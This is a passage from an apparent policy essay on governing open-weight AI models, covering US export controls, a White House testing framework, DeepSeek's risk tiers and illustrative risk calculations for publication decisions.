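The US government can restrict chip exports, and it has also restricted models that run on a company's own servers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

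Nobody can switch off published weights in this way. A January 2025 US rule would have required licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

A new rule could require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. According to an essay in Just Security, this would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. The rule would also apply only to developers subject to American law. Shutting down American open-weight development would shift users around the world to Chinese models without slowing China's progress, according to another essay in Just Security.

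Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping export controls that don't work and relying instead on the companies that provide access to models. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so hosting companies could stop much of its misuse even though the model comes from abroad. They could not stop a criminal group or government that runs it on its own chips.

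### Where US policy stands

In August 2026 the White House showed leading AI companies a voluntary framework for testing powerful models before release. Participating companies would submit closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Xinhua reported that the exemption holds for now, but that the government might review these models if their abilities jump.

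The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because nobody can recall open weights if a problem turns up later. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, as the industry says, but that they should be subject to the same duty to reduce risks as closed ones. Even if American open models trail the frontier, as a defender of the exemption could reply, they should still have to take the test, though most would probably pass.

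By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell exactly which models it covered, as Conner (2026) complains in *The Many Open Questions*. The government had also not banned Chinese open models or put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to particular foreign organizations, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table," according to Lawfare. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that relies on bans on government purchases, technical defenses against distillation and support for American competitors. These measures mostly address China and competition, and would not stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model.

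### Four decisions

The first section's formula, m × h + q − s, can show which missing fact matters most in a particular decision. The numbers below are invented. As before, each month sooner that dangerous capabilities arrive adds 0.05 percentage points to the probability of extinction.

| Decision | m × h | q | s | Total (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-efficiency paper, others would find the method soon | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | +0.0025 |
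| Training-efficiency paper, nobody else is close | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Interpretability paper | 0.0017 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.0083 |
| Public demonstration, 10% chance of a useful law | 0.025 | 0 | 0.02 | +0.005 |
| Public demonstration, 20% chance of a useful law | 0.025 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.015 |
| Confidential demonstration, 5% chance of a useful law | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.0075 |
| Open weights at the frontier | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.10 |
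| Open weights six months behind, no dangerous ability | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.015 |
| Open weights six months behind, with a dangerous ability | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.03 | +0.075 |

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to publish a method that halves the compute needed to train a model, a gain equal to about five months of growth in compute. If others would find the method long before AI becomes dangerous, the paper might bring the danger forward by only a day or two, by letting follow-up work start earlier. If nobody else is close to finding it, the paper might bring the danger forward by two months, which would do 40 times as much harm. The size of the harm therefore depends mainly on how long others would take to find the method. Publishing raises extinction risk in both cases, because a pure efficiency paper has almost no safety benefit to offset the harm. In the first case, though, the increase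 is small enough that the paper's scientific and economic value could reasonably outweigh it.

**One interpretability paper** probably speeds up AI by less than a day. Christiano estimated that several years of his work sped it up by only a few days, so assuming a full day is cautious. That day adds about 0.0017 percentage points to extinction risk, or 1 in 60,000. The paper is worth publishing if it reduces the risk by more than that, which depends on whether anyone uses it to make powerful models safer. A paper that also showed how to train models much more cheaply would need the same scrutiny as the efficiency paper.

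**A demonstration of a new autonomous ability.** Suppose a company has an agent that can run a research project for a month without help. Demonstrating it publicly, without releasing the model or method, might bring danger forward by half a month as rivals and investors react, which adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 points. But it might also persuade governments to pass a law that delays danger by four months, worth 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points. The demonstration then breaks even if it has a 0.025 / 0.2 = 12.5% chance of producing the law, so the decision depends mainly on how governments will respond. The company could instead show the agent confidentially to officials and outside evaluators. In the table, this beats a public demonstration that is twice as likely to succeed, because far fewer rivals react. A confidential briefing is less attractive if officials act only when voters are worried.

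**Open weights.** In this example, releasing a frontier model's weights adds more danger than it removes, while releasing a model six months behind the frontier reduces risk as long as the model can't do anything that threatens everyone. If it can, the later release does most of the harm a frontier release would. The most important unknown is therefore what the model can do once users remove its safeguards, and its distance from the frontier is only a rough guide to that. Waiting six months also helps defenders much more against cyberattacks than against pandemics.

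### Who judges

In each of these cases, the person who estimates the risk usually wants to publish, win customers or attract investors. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. DeepSeek also separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, but both groups work for the same company. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will reliably enforce their own commitments when safety conflicts with profit. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and two other companies failing grades in July, so DeepSeek has little record to support its new policy.

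Companies can also make opposite decisions about whether to release the weights of similar models. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. At about the same time, DeepSeek released an updated R1 with open weights, and it scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody outside the companies could tell without a common test.

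Government institutes could set such a test and require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough to release. This is close to the mandatory testing that Amodei wants. The judge would be more independent of the company, but governments have their own interests. For example, an agency that wants better cyber weapons may not be the best judge of a hacking model. Publishing the standards and allowing outside scientists to challenge decisions would help, but so far the White House has kept even its framework private.

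### When rivals don't comply

If one developer holds back a model, others may release something similar. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance of publishing its weights in any quarter. The expected wait for the first release is:

1 / (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 1.49 quarters

If one of five companies promises never to publish, the wait before another publishes grows to 1.69 quarters, about 19 days longer. But if only two companies are still willing to publish and one of them stops, the wait grows from 2.8 quarters to 5, more than six months longer. The same promise adds over ten times as much delay when most others have already made it. So a company that thinks stopping alone would achieve little can still have good reason to support an agreement.

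An essay in Lawfare rejects the argument, common among Americans who oppose regulation, that China would never accept similar limits. DeepSeek's policy and the Ministry of Commerce's meetings suggest that some people in Chinese companies and the government share the concern behind such limits, but neither commits China to anything. A test that applies to every model sold or hosted in a large market would put some pressure on foreign developers even without an agreement. It could not stop a developer willing to lose the market, or keep people from downloading the weights elsewhere.

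### Thresholds that move

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released, so a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any model people can download. It belongs in L2 and needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs either. Like any rule based on marginal risk, this one can let many small steps add up to a large danger. DeepSeek says it will record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, but how much this helps will depend heavily on the weight the committee gives to that record.

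The upper boundary depends on the closed models that companies sell. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models internal, a Chinese model could reach L3 while well behind them. If they release a much stronger model, the same Chinese model might fall back to L2, even though it is just as useful to an attacker.

The EU's compute threshold has a different problem, which is that it stays at 10²⁵ calculations while training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needed 10²⁵ calculations in 2023 would need about 5 × 10²³ in 2026, a twentieth as many. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk, but only after it notices the danger.

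A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid much of this drift, as long as developers tested every strong model against it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues that developers should test even models behind the frontier. DeepSeek's V3.2 is probably harmless, it says, but one of these models will eventually cross a dangerous threshold. Under DeepSeek's new tiers, that could happen with little warning. If a careless rival published a model beyond one of the red lines, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could be just as unacceptable and still qualify for L1, where the usual safety evaluation would be the only check.
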